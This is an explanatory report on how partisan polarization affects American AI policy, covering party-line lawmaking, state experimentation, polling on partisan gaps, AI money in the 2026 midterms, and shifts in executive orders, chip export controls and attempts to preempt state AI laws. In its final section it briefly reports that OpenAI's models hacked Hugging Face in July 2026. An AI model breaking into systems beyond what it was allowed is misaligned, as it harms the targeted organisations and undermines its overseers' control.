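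The record of Congress mostly supports the person who thought half was too little. According to Curry and Lee, a president whose party controls both chambers can expect to pass only one or two important laws without any votes from the other party. AI safety would have to compete for those places with taxes and health care, which matter more to most voters. They list seven party-line victories since 2009, six of which depended on special procedures that avoid the Senate's 60-vote requirement. The exception was the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010, which tightened financial regulation after a banking crisis and is probably the nearest parallel to an AI safety law. Democrats then had 59 senators and still needed a few Republican votes.

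These procedures also make it easier to remove rules than to write them. In 2017 and 2018, Republicans canceled a series of recent agency regulations under the Congressional Review Act, which requires only a simple majority in each chamber and the president's signature. A new testing requirement would usually need 60 votes in the Senate. So if the parties divide over AI, the party that wants fewer rules has an advantage, even when both win elections equally often.

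Butler, a political scientist then at Yale, argued that polarized parties have reason to deny each other credit, so one party's adoption of an idea can also turn the other against it, even if the other might have accepted it otherwise. Binder, drawing on Lee's earlier research, adds that close elections make waiting more attractive, because a party that may soon have full control has less reason to accept half of what it wants now. Party competition is therefore most likely to help when the public already agrees on the goal and the parties compete over who can achieve it. Advocates who side with a party before the public agrees take a bigger risk.

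### Correcting mistakes and leaving room for the states

Nobody knows which AI rules work, so governments will adopt some bad ones, and an opposition that wants to repeal them can be useful. In later work, Mayhew argued that the apparent defects of the American system are usually temporary or correctable, and a change of party is one way to correct them.

Whether reversals help depends on which rules they remove. Suppose a government leaves behind 100 rules, of which 60 each do one unit of good and 40 each do one unit of harm, for a net benefit of 20.

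| What the next government repeals | Good rules left | Bad rules left | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Half of all rules | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Half of the bad rules and a tenth of the good ones | 54 | 20 | 34 |

A government that repeals rules because its opponents wrote them belongs in the second row of the table. To belong in the third, it would need evidence about how the rules performed, and a president who revokes an order on the first day in office usually has little. Thrower's finding that most executive orders survive a change of party suggests that presidents choose which ones to revoke. But they may be revoking the orders their supporters dislike rather than the ones that work badly.

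A slow Congress may also produce laws that last. An essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organization, argues that major reforms are more likely to survive if they pass under divided government, because both parties have supported them. Curry and Lee's study of party-line laws is consistent with this argument, finding that at least half led to sustained efforts at repeal. In 2025, Republicans cut back the clean-energy tax credits passed in 2022, after companies and households had committed billions of dollars expecting the credits to continue. A slow bipartisan AI law might therefore be more valuable than a quick partisan one, unless the harm it is meant to prevent occurs before it passes.

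When the federal government fails to act, states can try different approaches. Senators of both parties protected that freedom in 2025, when they voted 99–1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. If five states acted independently and each had a 20% chance of finding a workable rule, there would be a 67% chance that at least one succeeded.

States learn from one another only if their policies differ and someone can compare the results. A developer usually sells the same model everywhere, so the strictest large state may in effect set the rule for the whole country. That could be good for safety, but it would leave no differing policies to compare. States also struggle to judge threats that involve classified information, and they can't negotiate with China. A catastrophe that began under one state's weak rules would not stay inside its borders. State experiments are more useful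 for consumer protection or discrimination, where failures are smaller and easier to see.

### Other obstacles

Skeptics think that lobbying, officials' limited technical knowledge and rivalry with China would delay AI rules even in a country whose parties got along, and they are probably right.

People who think polarization has little effect can also point to the speed of AI progress. Suppose a law takes three years to pass in calm conditions and five in polarized ones. If the danger it addresses arrives in four years, polarization makes the law late. If the danger arrives in one year, the law is late with or without polarization. However, three years is not a fixed minimum. Congress passed the Patriot Act within weeks of September 11, so the argument depends on whether the parties could act that quickly on a warning rather than after an attack.

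Polarization can still do harm when other obstacles are larger, because a good law may need to overcome all of them. Suppose that a law requires officials who understand the problem, an industry that doesn't block the bill and parties that agree, and that each condition is independent and has a 50% chance. The chance of a law is then 12.5%, and removing party conflict would double it to 25%. If the first two conditions had only a 20% chance each, removing party conflict would still double the chance, but only from 2% to 4%. Someone with limited time might then do better to work on technical expertise or on the industry's influence.

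The obstacles also affect one another, so it is hard to say how much delay each one causes. When either party can stop most bills, a company that opposes a bill has to persuade only one party. Polarization therefore probably matters more for the industry's power to block rules than for the pressure to keep up with China, since a united country could also agree to race.

### If the important years come soon

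Many of the people most worried about AI expect the decisive events within a few years. If they are right, the outcome depends on whether the people in office when the dangerous systems arrive are competent and take the danger seriously, and hardly at all on whether a policy can survive for decades.

The American election calendar gives this argument some support. The Democratic majorities elected in November 2026 take office on January 3, 2027. The next presidential election is on November 7, 2028, and President Trump's successor takes office on January 20, 2029. Until then, a reversal of executive policy would most likely come from Trump changing his mind.

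But forecasts differ too much to assume that everything important will happen by then. In July 2026, forecasts on the site Metaculus put the first "weakly general" AI in August 2028 and the first general AI system in October 2032. Experts surveyed that spring by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a median forecast of 2050 for AI that could outperform top professionals in almost every mainly non-physical job, assuming it arrives before 2100. The institute thinks its typical expert has been underestimating progress. The table shows the chance that a rule issued in 2027 would still be in force on each date, using the same chances of reversal at each presidential election as before.

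| Forecast | Date | Presidential elections to survive | Still in force (15% chance of reversal) | Still in force (50% chance of reversal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | August 2028 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Metaculus, general AI | October 2032 | 1 | 85% | 50% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 2050 | 6 | 38% | 2% |

Swings therefore matter little if the earliest date is right and a great deal if the latest is. The dates also mark only when a system might first exist, and governments would have to keep controlling such systems for years afterward.

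Even if general AI arrives on the earliest date, polarization could cause harmful gridlock. Throughout 2027 and 2028, a new AI law will have to pass a Democratic Congress and be signed by a Republican president, unless Congress can override a veto. A two-year delay would do little harm if general AI is decades away, but it would use up all the available time if the important decisions come before 2029. Companies may also put off spending on compliance until they know who wins the 2028 election.

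Polarization may also affect who is in office. Voters who strongly dislike the other party rarely switch sides over a single issue, so a candidate's competence on AI will probably decide few votes in 2028. If the years after that election are decisive for AI, the country may go through them with leaders it chose for other reasons.

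## Whether AI has become a party issue in the United States

Partisan conflict is most likely to stall or reverse AI policy once the parties take opposite sides on it, which they had not done in the early 2020s. By late 2026, Democrats were more worried about AI than Republicans and trusted most AI companies less, but majorities of both parties still wanted more regulation.

### How a new issue becomes partisan

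Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, studied American state legislatures between 2019 and 2022, when few politicians had a settled position on AI. They describe four "partisan triggers" that can lead legislators to treat a new issue as an old party dispute:

- How people define the problem. The complaint that nobody can see how an algorithm works belongs to neither party, but the complaint that it discriminates by race reopens a familiar argument.
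- Which policy tool they propose. Republicans accept a duty to notify people more easily than new powers for an agency.
- Who takes part. Legislators of both parties may listen to professors, while a contest between business associations and civil rights groups looks like many earlier ones.
- Which policy subsystem handles the bill. A bill that goes through the criminal justice subsystem picks up the parties' existing quarrels about criminal justice.

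AI could fit into many subsystems, so a bill's supporters have some choice about where to put it. Jacobson and colleagues call this "subsystem shopping."

In 2019, Idaho legislators considered a bill on software that helps courts decide whether to release defendants before trial. The first version required proof that the software was free of bias. Some opponents denied that there was any racial bias, and others said the existing bail system was less fair than the software. The Republican sponsor dropped the requirement but kept a rule that opened the software's documents to public inspection, even if a company claimed trade secrets. Supporters also presented the bill as a response to government use of technology in general, and a witness described a lawsuit over algorithms in the state's Medicaid program. The Republican-dominated legislature passed the bill unanimously. The bail insurance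 industry, which loses business when courts release people without bail, had helped write it.

In Illinois, Republican opposition to rules on AI in hiring depended on the policy tool. A 2019 law requiring employers to notify job applicants and get their consent before using AI to review video interviews passed with support from both parties. Two years later, an amendment required employers who relied only on AI to choose whom to interview in person to report the race and ethnicity of applicants and hires. A small group of Republicans voted against the amendment, even though it had no enforcement provisions.

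Colorado passed two AI laws a year apart, the first on a party-line vote and the second with some Republican support. The 2021 law, on discrimination in insurance pricing, set ten insurance associations against twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups. No academics testified. The 2022 law paused purchases of facial recognition systems by police and public schools. Six academics testified for it and only two witnesses opposed it, one of them from the facial recognition company Clearview AI. Some Republicans who had spoken against the insurance bill voted for this one, although it was the tougher measure.

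The Colorado laws differed in their subject, their witnesses and the strength of the opposing lobby, so comparing them can't show which difference won over the Republicans. The comparison does suggest that a strict rule can get votes from both parties when the businesses that use a technology are divided or absent.

Jacobson and colleagues also surveyed state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022. The two parties gave similar answers to general questions. About 65% of legislators thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, and 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans called its social and ethical risks a major concern. The parties differed more on what to do, with 67% of Democrats but only 38% of Republicans choosing formal regulation. Most Republicans preferred looser oversight. The parties also differed on uses of AI that touched existing disputes. Half of Democrats but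 only 18% of Republicans thought the risks of police use outweighed the benefits. For self-driving cars, the figures were 28% and 31%.

Jacobson and colleagues warn of "pseudo-consensus". Republicans may support a notification rule to prevent stricter ones, while Democrats may support it as a first step toward them. The agreement would end as soon as someone proposed a stricter rule, as it began to do in Illinois.

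The survey is a weak basis for exact figures. Jacobson and colleagues emailed 7,355 legislators, and 129 offices in 44 states replied, a response rate of about 2%. Republicans made up 65% of the sample but 54% of all state legislators. With only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, a party gap usually has to reach roughly 18 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. The gap on police use is large enough to detect, but moderate gaps could still exist on questions where the survey found no significant difference.

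The case studies cover four of the five AI regulations that states enacted in the period. They exclude bills that failed because of party conflict, so the study probably understates how often the triggers prevented a law. The study also ends before most Americans had heard of ChatGPT. Jacobson and colleagues think the opportunity for agreement has narrowed since then, as AI developers have learned to lobby and proposals have become stricter.

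Among local officials, however, the party gap in support for AI regulation halved between 2022 and 2023, from 32 points to 16. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* reports surveys of 524 elected county, city and township officials in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and 504 in 2023, after it. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 75% to 84% among Democrats and from 43% to 68% among Republicans. The public was paying far more attention to AI by 2023, but this did not immediately widen the gap between these officials.

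The parties differed more on specific policies than on AI's likely effects. Democrats were more supportive of most proposals, including checks for bias in hiring software and subsidies for American chip factories. A majority of the officials expected AI to increase political polarization.

### What the polls measure

Public opinion polls measure at least three separate things: whether people worry about AI, whether they want the government to regulate it, and whether they view it favorably. Someone can like AI and still want the government to test it, so a party gap on one question doesn't imply a gap on the others.

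The best evidence of how opinion has changed comes from surveys that recruit people at random and repeat the same question. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI and its impact* (2026) tracks answers to one question about concern since 2021. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares two surveys of mostly the same people, taken four months apart. Most other polls measure opinion only once, including one that Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues (2025) conducted at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the AP-NORC poll described in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*.

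Tracking general opinions of AI over time requires combining results from different pollsters. Axios' *U.S. public opinion is evenly split on AI* (2023) reports an early Ipsos result, and Fox News' *Voter sentiment on AI improves, but skepticism remains* (2025) reports a result from two years later. The 2026 results come from an NBC News poll in Newsmax's *Poll* (2026), a survey of corporate reputations by Axios (2026) and the Harris Poll, and an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

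The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, calls for more caution in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), and its *New Polling* (2026) quotes an ally who uses the institute's results to demand legislation. The institute surveyed people who had signed up for online surveys and found that concern about AI rises steeply with age. The NBC, ABC and AP-NORC polls all found more concern or negativity among young adults, so the institute's sample may be unusual.

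In the table, a positive gap means that more Democrats than Republicans gave the answer.

| Question | Survey and date | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Concern** | | | | |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Pew Research Center, 2023 | 46% | 59% | −13 |
| Same question | Pew Research Center, June 2025 | 51% | 50% | +1 |
| Same question | Pew Research Center, June 2026 | 56% | 49% | +7 |
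| AI will threaten the future of humanity | Eichen and colleagues, April 2025 | 60% | 53% | +7 |
| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC, in the Los Angeles Times, September 2026 | about three-quarters | about half | about +25 |
| **Regulation** | | | | |
| Government should strictly regulate AI | Eichen and colleagues, April 2025 | 66% | 54% | +12 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | 77% | 53% | +24 |
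| Same question | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 80% | 58% | +22 |
| Mandatory standards rather than no regulation | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 82% | 77% | +5 |
| **Favorability** | | | | |
| Negative view of AI | Ipsos, in Axios, April 2023 | 38% | 50% | −12 |
| AI is bad for society | Fox News, June 2025 | 46% | 42% | +4 |
| Negative view of AI | NBC News, in Newsmax, February–March 2026 | 56% | 33% | +23 |
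| Opinion of AI more positive than a year ago | Axios and Harris, May 2026 | 35% | 44% | −9 |
| AI is bad for society | ABC News, in The Pulse of NH, October 2026 | 63% | 47% | +16 |

### Where the gap is growing

Republicans were more concerned about AI than Democrats in 2023, but by 2026 Democrats were the more concerned party. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) reported that the two were equally concerned in 2025. The 2026 gap is only about half as wide as the 2023 gap, but it has been growing.

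The share of U.S. adults who were more concerned than excited about AI was 52% in both 2023 and 2026, but concern shifted from Republicans to Democrats, which is close to a textbook case of partisan sorting. The shift came mainly from liberal Democrats, among whom concern rose from 45% to 63%, and conservative Republicans, among whom it fell by 14 points. Moderates in both parties hardly changed. Democrats also became more likely than Republicans to think AI would lead to fewer jobs. In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats thought so, compared with 68% and 75% in 2026.

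Pew's question can miss an increase in worry, because someone who was already more concerned than excited can become much more worried without changing their answer. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, from December 2025, found that 63% of voters were extremely or very worried about AI, up seven points from two years earlier. Worry rose by 10 points among Democrats and 13 among liberals.

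General opinions of AI have moved in the same direction as concern. The polls in the table used different wording and methods, so the change from −12 to +23 is approximate. But Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*, from April 2026, found the same division, with 53% of Republicans viewing AI favorably and 61% of Democrats unfavorably. Opinions of companies have also split by party. OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026, and the party gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X.

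Democrats and Republicans differ on regulation, but there is little sign that the gap is growing. The share who thought the government had done too little rose slightly in both parties between Annenberg's two surveys, and the two-point change in the gap is well within sampling error. The surveys were only four months apart, though, and an older series with the same question would be more informative. In Georgia, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) found a gap of similar size in October, when 82% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans wanted the government to do more to regulate AI instead of leaving it to the companies.

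Opposition to data centers, the buildings full of computers that run AI, grew quickly in both parties. In Annenberg's surveys, the share who opposed new ones in their area rose from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans. The gap between the parties was much wider in the Georgia poll, where 79% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans opposed building more. That may be because of the state or how the question was worded.

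Poll results on AI regulation depend on how the question is worded. The AI Policy Institute asked the same 1,007 people about government review of advanced models in several ways. In one version, 64% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans supported a formal review before release. In another, reported by the Miami Herald, the figures were 76% and 64%. Only about 339 respondents were Republicans, so a gap of a few points in either direction means little. The institute calls partisan differences "negligible", but Annenberg's better sample suggests they are not.

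Eichen and colleagues also concluded that the parties agreed, because party had no significant effect on support for strict regulation after controlling for ideology, age, income and other traits. But ideology overlaps heavily with party in the United States. Controlling for it means comparing, for example, liberal Republicans with equally liberal Democrats, and there are few liberal Republicans. The unadjusted 12-point difference between the parties is more useful to a politician counting votes.

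The gap between the parties varies with the subject of the question, roughly as Jacobson and colleagues would expect. In the ABC poll, majorities of both parties saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, a fairly new worry. On the older subject of economic inequality, 66% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans saw a high risk. The gap on human extinction was in between, at 40% and 24%. Republicans were more supportive than Democrats of measures that the AI Policy Institute presented in terms of national security. For example, 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats supported export controls.

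But polls have not always found this divide over inequality. In a Fox poll from December 2025, a little over four in ten people in each party expected AI to widen the income gap. Either the parties' views diverged within a year, or people answer differently when asked to rate a risk.

### Whether party leaders caused the change

Party cues could explain much of this. President Trump has embraced the AI industry, which may reassure Republicans and alarm Democrats. A fair test would describe the same AI bill to everyone, tell a random third that Trump supports it and another third that Democratic leaders do, and give the rest no names. None of the polls in the table did this. In Myrick's experiment on foreign crises, people judged the same action differently depending on which president took it, but AI may be different because neither party has a long record on it.

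The timing offers some support for the idea that people follow party cues on AI. In Pew's series, Democratic concern rose from 46% in 2024 to 56% in 2026, after Trump returned to office, while Republican concern fell from 55% to 49%. But Trump's return cannot be the whole explanation, because the largest rise among Democrats, from 31% to 46%, came between 2022 and 2023, under President Biden, and Republican concern had begun to fall by 2024.

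Company reputations fit this pattern as well. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons and fought the Trump administration over it. Republicans and Democrats rated Anthropic's reputation within one point of each other. OpenAI had no such public fight, and the parties' ratings of it differed by 12 points. But the dispute may not explain the difference, because Anthropic also had a much better reputation overall, as companies with narrower partisan gaps generally did.

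Other explanations for the Democrats' shift are possible. Young adults lean Democratic and have more reason to fear that AI will take entry-level jobs. Elon Musk's work for the administration may have soured Democrats on technology companies. AI also became more capable over these years, though that alone would not explain why conservative Republicans became less worried.

Republicans receive mixed cues, which may be why so many of them still favor regulation. According to Politico's *Poll* (2026), Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida opposed Trump's attempts to override state AI laws and proposed an AI "bill of rights", while the administration told Republicans in Utah that it categorically opposed their AI safety bill. Dean Ball, who led the writing of Trump's AI Action Plan, thought Republican voters were "by and large" unconvinced that having no regulation was best.

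Neither party has a clear advantage with voters on AI yet. In the NBC poll, 20% of voters thought Republicans would handle AI better, 19% chose Democrats, 24% thought the parties were about the same and 33% thought neither was doing a good job. In AP-NORC's poll six months later, about four in ten adults trusted neither party on AI, and only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party was better. In Fox's April poll, which required voters to choose a party, Democrats led 51% to 46%, within the margin of error.

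The partisan gap is far wider when a question names politicians. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) asked whether Kamala Harris would have done better than Trump in eight areas of policy. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans thought so. Annenberg stresses that this 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, with gaps of 75 or 76 points on the economy, inflation and immigration. But it is almost three times the gap on whether the government had regulated AI too little. The answers partly reflect opinions of Harris and Trump themselves. If voters see AI bills mainly as one leader's project, opinion on the bills could become more like opinion on the leader.

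### Money in the midterms

AI money first played a large part in US elections in November 2026, when Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Two networks of political committees, both funded largely by people from the technology industry, spent on opposite sides. A syndicated report in NDTV Profit (2026) gives their results.

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stricter AI regulation | Light federal regulation |
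| Prominent funders | Anthropic, Dario Amodei | Marc Andreessen, Greg Brockman of OpenAI |
| Spending | Over $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 17 | 48 |
| Winners | 10 | 41, with two races undecided |

Leading the Future's candidates won more often than the other network's, 85% of the time against 59%, but many were in safe seats. If, for example, 38 of the 48 were in seats that their party wins 95% of the time and the other ten were in even races, about 41 of them, or 85%, would have won even if the network had spent nothing. Both networks also had a reason to back likely winners, since a donor gains access only to someone who takes office.

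The advertisements are even weaker evidence of what voters think of AI. *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) reported that the two networks' television and digital ads largely avoided the subject. An ad about taxes or crime can help elect a candidate whose views on AI suit the network, but that victory would not show that voters shared those views.

The best-known fight between Leading the Future and Public First took place inside the Democratic Party. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, ran in a June primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat him, Public First spent $15 million to help him, and he lost. The win also cost Leading the Future donations. Employees of OpenAI protested, and Brockman, the company's president, who had already given $25 million, withdrew a planned donation of another $25 million.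 Ron Conway, the only Democratic funder the network had named, said in October that he would not give again.

Leading the Future's spending didn't reliably win candidates' agreement or their elections. The group spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, who became governor-elect of Florida and supported state AI rules that its funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails on AI. The group also spent more than $4.1 million on Darline Graham, a Republican who lost a Senate race in heavily Republican South Carolina.

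Both networks supported candidates from both parties. Public First helped Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican who has introduced a bill on evaluating AI systems for nuclear risks, and Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat who co-chairs her party's House commission on AI. This bipartisan support is some of the best evidence that AI still doesn't divide politicians by party. The networks' spending was small compared with the more than $445 million that Musk spent on the elections.

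Other groups tried to make AI a campaign issue, some along party lines. Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group, ran ads in Michigan, Wisconsin, Arizona and Pennsylvania criticizing Republicans' records on AI. Guardrails Alliance, which wants more regulation, criticized candidates from both parties. In Michigan, the Democratic Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed called AI the most important issue of the campaign and proposed a new cabinet department to regulate it. Dozens of Democrats won after running against the technology industry.

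### How much AI had to do with the result

Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, says anger over data centers helped Democrats win. But the Cato Institute (2026) argues that AI was on many voters' minds and did not decide many votes.

In October, a New York Times and Siena poll found that fewer than 1% of voters considered AI and data centers the most important issue in their vote for Congress, and a Gallup poll ranked them tenth of eleven issues. But in NBC's exit polls, 57% of voters in Texas, 55% in Ohio and 53% in Mississippi called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. These results are compatible because a voter can call many issues major factors but name only one as the most important.

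The share of voters who named AI as their top issue gives a rough limit on its direct effect on the election. If 1% of voters decided mainly on AI, and all of them switched from a Republican to a Democrat, the margin between the parties would change by two points, enough to decide a close race but not to produce a national landslide. AI could have had a larger effect through other issues, since a voter angry about an electricity bill that a data center helped to raise would probably name the cost of living as their top issue.

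In the exit polls, voters who called AI a crucial or major factor were more likely to have chosen the Democrat, but many would have done so anyway. Democrats were already more worried about AI, and people often give reasons for a choice they made on other grounds.

Democrats could have expected gains even without AI. The president's party has lost House seats in all but two midterm elections since the Second World War, and the economy was voters' main concern in 2026. To isolate the effect of AI, researchers would need to compare how the Democratic vote changed since 2024 in places with a proposed data center and in similar places without one. They could also compare Democrats who campaigned on AI with similar Democrats who did not. If AI helped Democrats, the first group in each comparison should have gained more.

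Ballot measures are more direct evidence because voters decided on them separately from candidates. Forty-three cities voted to restrict data centers. The Cato Institute notes that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio and that they ranged from bans to rules on zoning and approval. Ohio voted for Trump three times, so some of the support for these measures probably came from Republicans, although cities tend to be more Democratic than their states.

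These votes concerned land, water and electricity more than the safety of frontier AI. Georgians who opposed more data centers mostly gave reasons like these. The AI Policy Institute found that support for a local ban fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative was a data center whose AI systems had to meet safety and other standards, including job protections. Some opponents may see data centers as a symbol of AI as a whole. Even so, a member of Congress could satisfy many of them with a bill on electricity prices that did nothing about dangerous models.

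In NBC's national exit poll, two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good. The new members of Congress who know most about regulating AI include two Democrats, Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California, who wrote two of the most sweeping state AI laws. If Democrats like them become the best-known supporters of AI regulation, Republican voters may get their first clear party cue to oppose it, unless Republicans such as Josh Hawley remain equally visible supporters.

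## Whether AI policy has swung, and whether polarization caused it

American AI policy swung when Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden in January 2025. It then changed direction several more times under Trump, which a change of party cannot explain. How easily a policy can be reversed also depends on whether it is an executive order, an agency rule or a statute.

### Biden's order and what outlived it

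Biden signed Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), on October 30, 2023. It gave tasks to dozens of agencies, but its strictest section applied to a handful of companies. Anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations had to tell the government about the training, the security of the finished model and the results of its safety tests. Congress had passed no AI law requiring these reports. As the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, pointed out, Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law about supplying the country's defense. The Commerce Department proposed a rule in 2024 to make the reports quarterly, but never finalized it.

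Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day in office, along with many other Biden orders. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which directed his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of American "AI dominance". The review came after the revocation, so the review's findings cannot have been the reason for revoking the order. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025) presented the change as a promise kept and called Biden's order "dangerous".

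The reporting duty disappeared, and so did much of the order's material on discrimination. But Trump told his budget office to revise two Biden memoranda on how federal agencies use AI. The replacements of April 2025 kept the agencies' chief AI officers, their public lists of AI uses and the extra checks on risky systems. They called these systems "high-impact" instead of "rights-impacting" or "safety-impacting", the terms in Biden's memoranda.

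The AI Safety Institute survived in much the same way. The Biden administration had set it up in 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, without a statute of its own, so Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could remake it by announcement. In June 2025 he renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He narrowed its mission to focus on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and told it to oppose burdensome foreign rules. Companies could still have their models tested there voluntarily.

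### Chips for China

The diffusion rule was Biden's attempt to control where advanced AI chips went. It sorted countries into tiers, limited how many chips most of them could buy, and restricted exports of the trained parameters of the most advanced closed models. The Commerce Department issued it on January 15, 2025, five days before Biden left office, and companies were to comply from May 15. On May 13 the department announced that it would not enforce the rule. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security promised a formal rescission and a replacement. Both took another eighteen months, during which the rule stayed in the regulations but nobody had to follow it.

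Policy on sales to China changed more often. In April 2025 the Trump administration began to require licenses for Nvidia's H20, a chip the company had designed to fall just within Biden's limits, and sales stopped. In July the administration said it would grant the licenses. In December it allowed sales of the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers in exchange for 25% of the revenue, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. Lau and colleagues describe licensing records that show approvals for nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips by May 2026, including 150,000 for the Chinese internet company Tencent. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China.

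In November 2026 the administration tightened controls again. Chinese companies could not freely import the best chips, but they could rent time on them in other countries. A rule in force from November 19 requires a license to supply advanced chips to any data center in the world that provides large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", about what 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. The rule also requires licenses for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies.

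The same document formally rescinded the diffusion rule, yet the title of Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) borrows that rule's name. Both the old and new rules cover third countries because chips or computing power might reach China through them. But Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the new rule replaces the worldwide license requirement and the controls on trained models with narrower restrictions. Biden's approach returned in part under an administration whose head of export controls had called Biden's AI policies ill-conceived.

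### Six attempts to override the states

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Senators rewrote the ban to make it a condition of some federal money. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year version with the ban's main sponsor, Ted Cruz, then abandoned the deal and moved to strike the ban. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on July 1. That margin exaggerates how much senators agreed, since even Cruz voted for removal once it was clear that the ban would fail. But the vote shows that Republican leaders could not unite their party behind preempting state AI laws, even in a bill that needed only a simple majority.

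*GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported a second attempt that November. On December 11, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order works indirectly. It created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and it cut off some broadband money to states whose laws the administration considers "onerous". It also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to say when state laws conflict with federal consumer protection (Daily Compilation of Presidential Documents, 2025).

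| Date | Instrument | Intended effect on state AI laws | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–July 2025 | Budget bill | No enforcement for ten years | Removed, 99–1 |
| November 2025 | Republican proposal in Congress | No enforcement | Not enacted |
| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | Lawsuits and loss of some funding | In force |
| March 2026 | White House legislative framework | One "minimally burdensome" national standard | No statute |
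| July 2026 | Proposed FTC policy statement | Conflicting laws treated as preempted | Still a proposal |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, a House bill | No new state duties on developers in three areas | Under revision |

None of these measures has produced a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out. The article describes the objections of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group that disputes that the administration has any power to override state laws. The FTC voted 2 to 0 for its proposal, but the commission had no Democratic members by then, so the unanimous vote does not show that the parties agreed.

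The FRONTIER Act did begin as a bipartisan proposal. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) described an early version in June from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The bill they introduced on July 23 covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order. It would stop states from adding requirements for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. Two weeks after the Democrats won Congress, Trahan proposed letting stricter state laws stand and overriding only weaker ones.

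From May 2025 to July 2026 the administration and its allies pushed consistently in one direction, though businesses still could not tell which state laws would survive. The policy stalled rather than swung. It failed to pass six times in a row, and much of the resistance came from Republicans.

### The response to the incidents of 2026

The White House had begun moving back toward oversight of frontier models before OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. In early June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up voluntary federal access to some advanced models before their release. According to WSGR Data Advisor, it also directed the Treasury to help set up a clearinghouse where government and industry would coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some of the tasks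 in Trump's order resemble those in the Biden order he had revoked.

Trump had postponed the signing from May, and the order became weaker in the meantime. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reported that an earlier outline gave the government 90 days to assess a model, while the final version gave it less time and explicitly ruled out licensing. Under Biden, companies had to report their test results but did not have to let officials examine a model before release. Such examinations were voluntary under Trump.

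Congress introduced bills but passed no law. By mid-September, members of both chambers had introduced dozens of measures to regulate the industry or help it grow, according to Bullis (2026) in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. Republicans controlled both chambers and the presidency at the time. Senate rules still let Democrats block most bills, but some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay a recess until the House had passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*.

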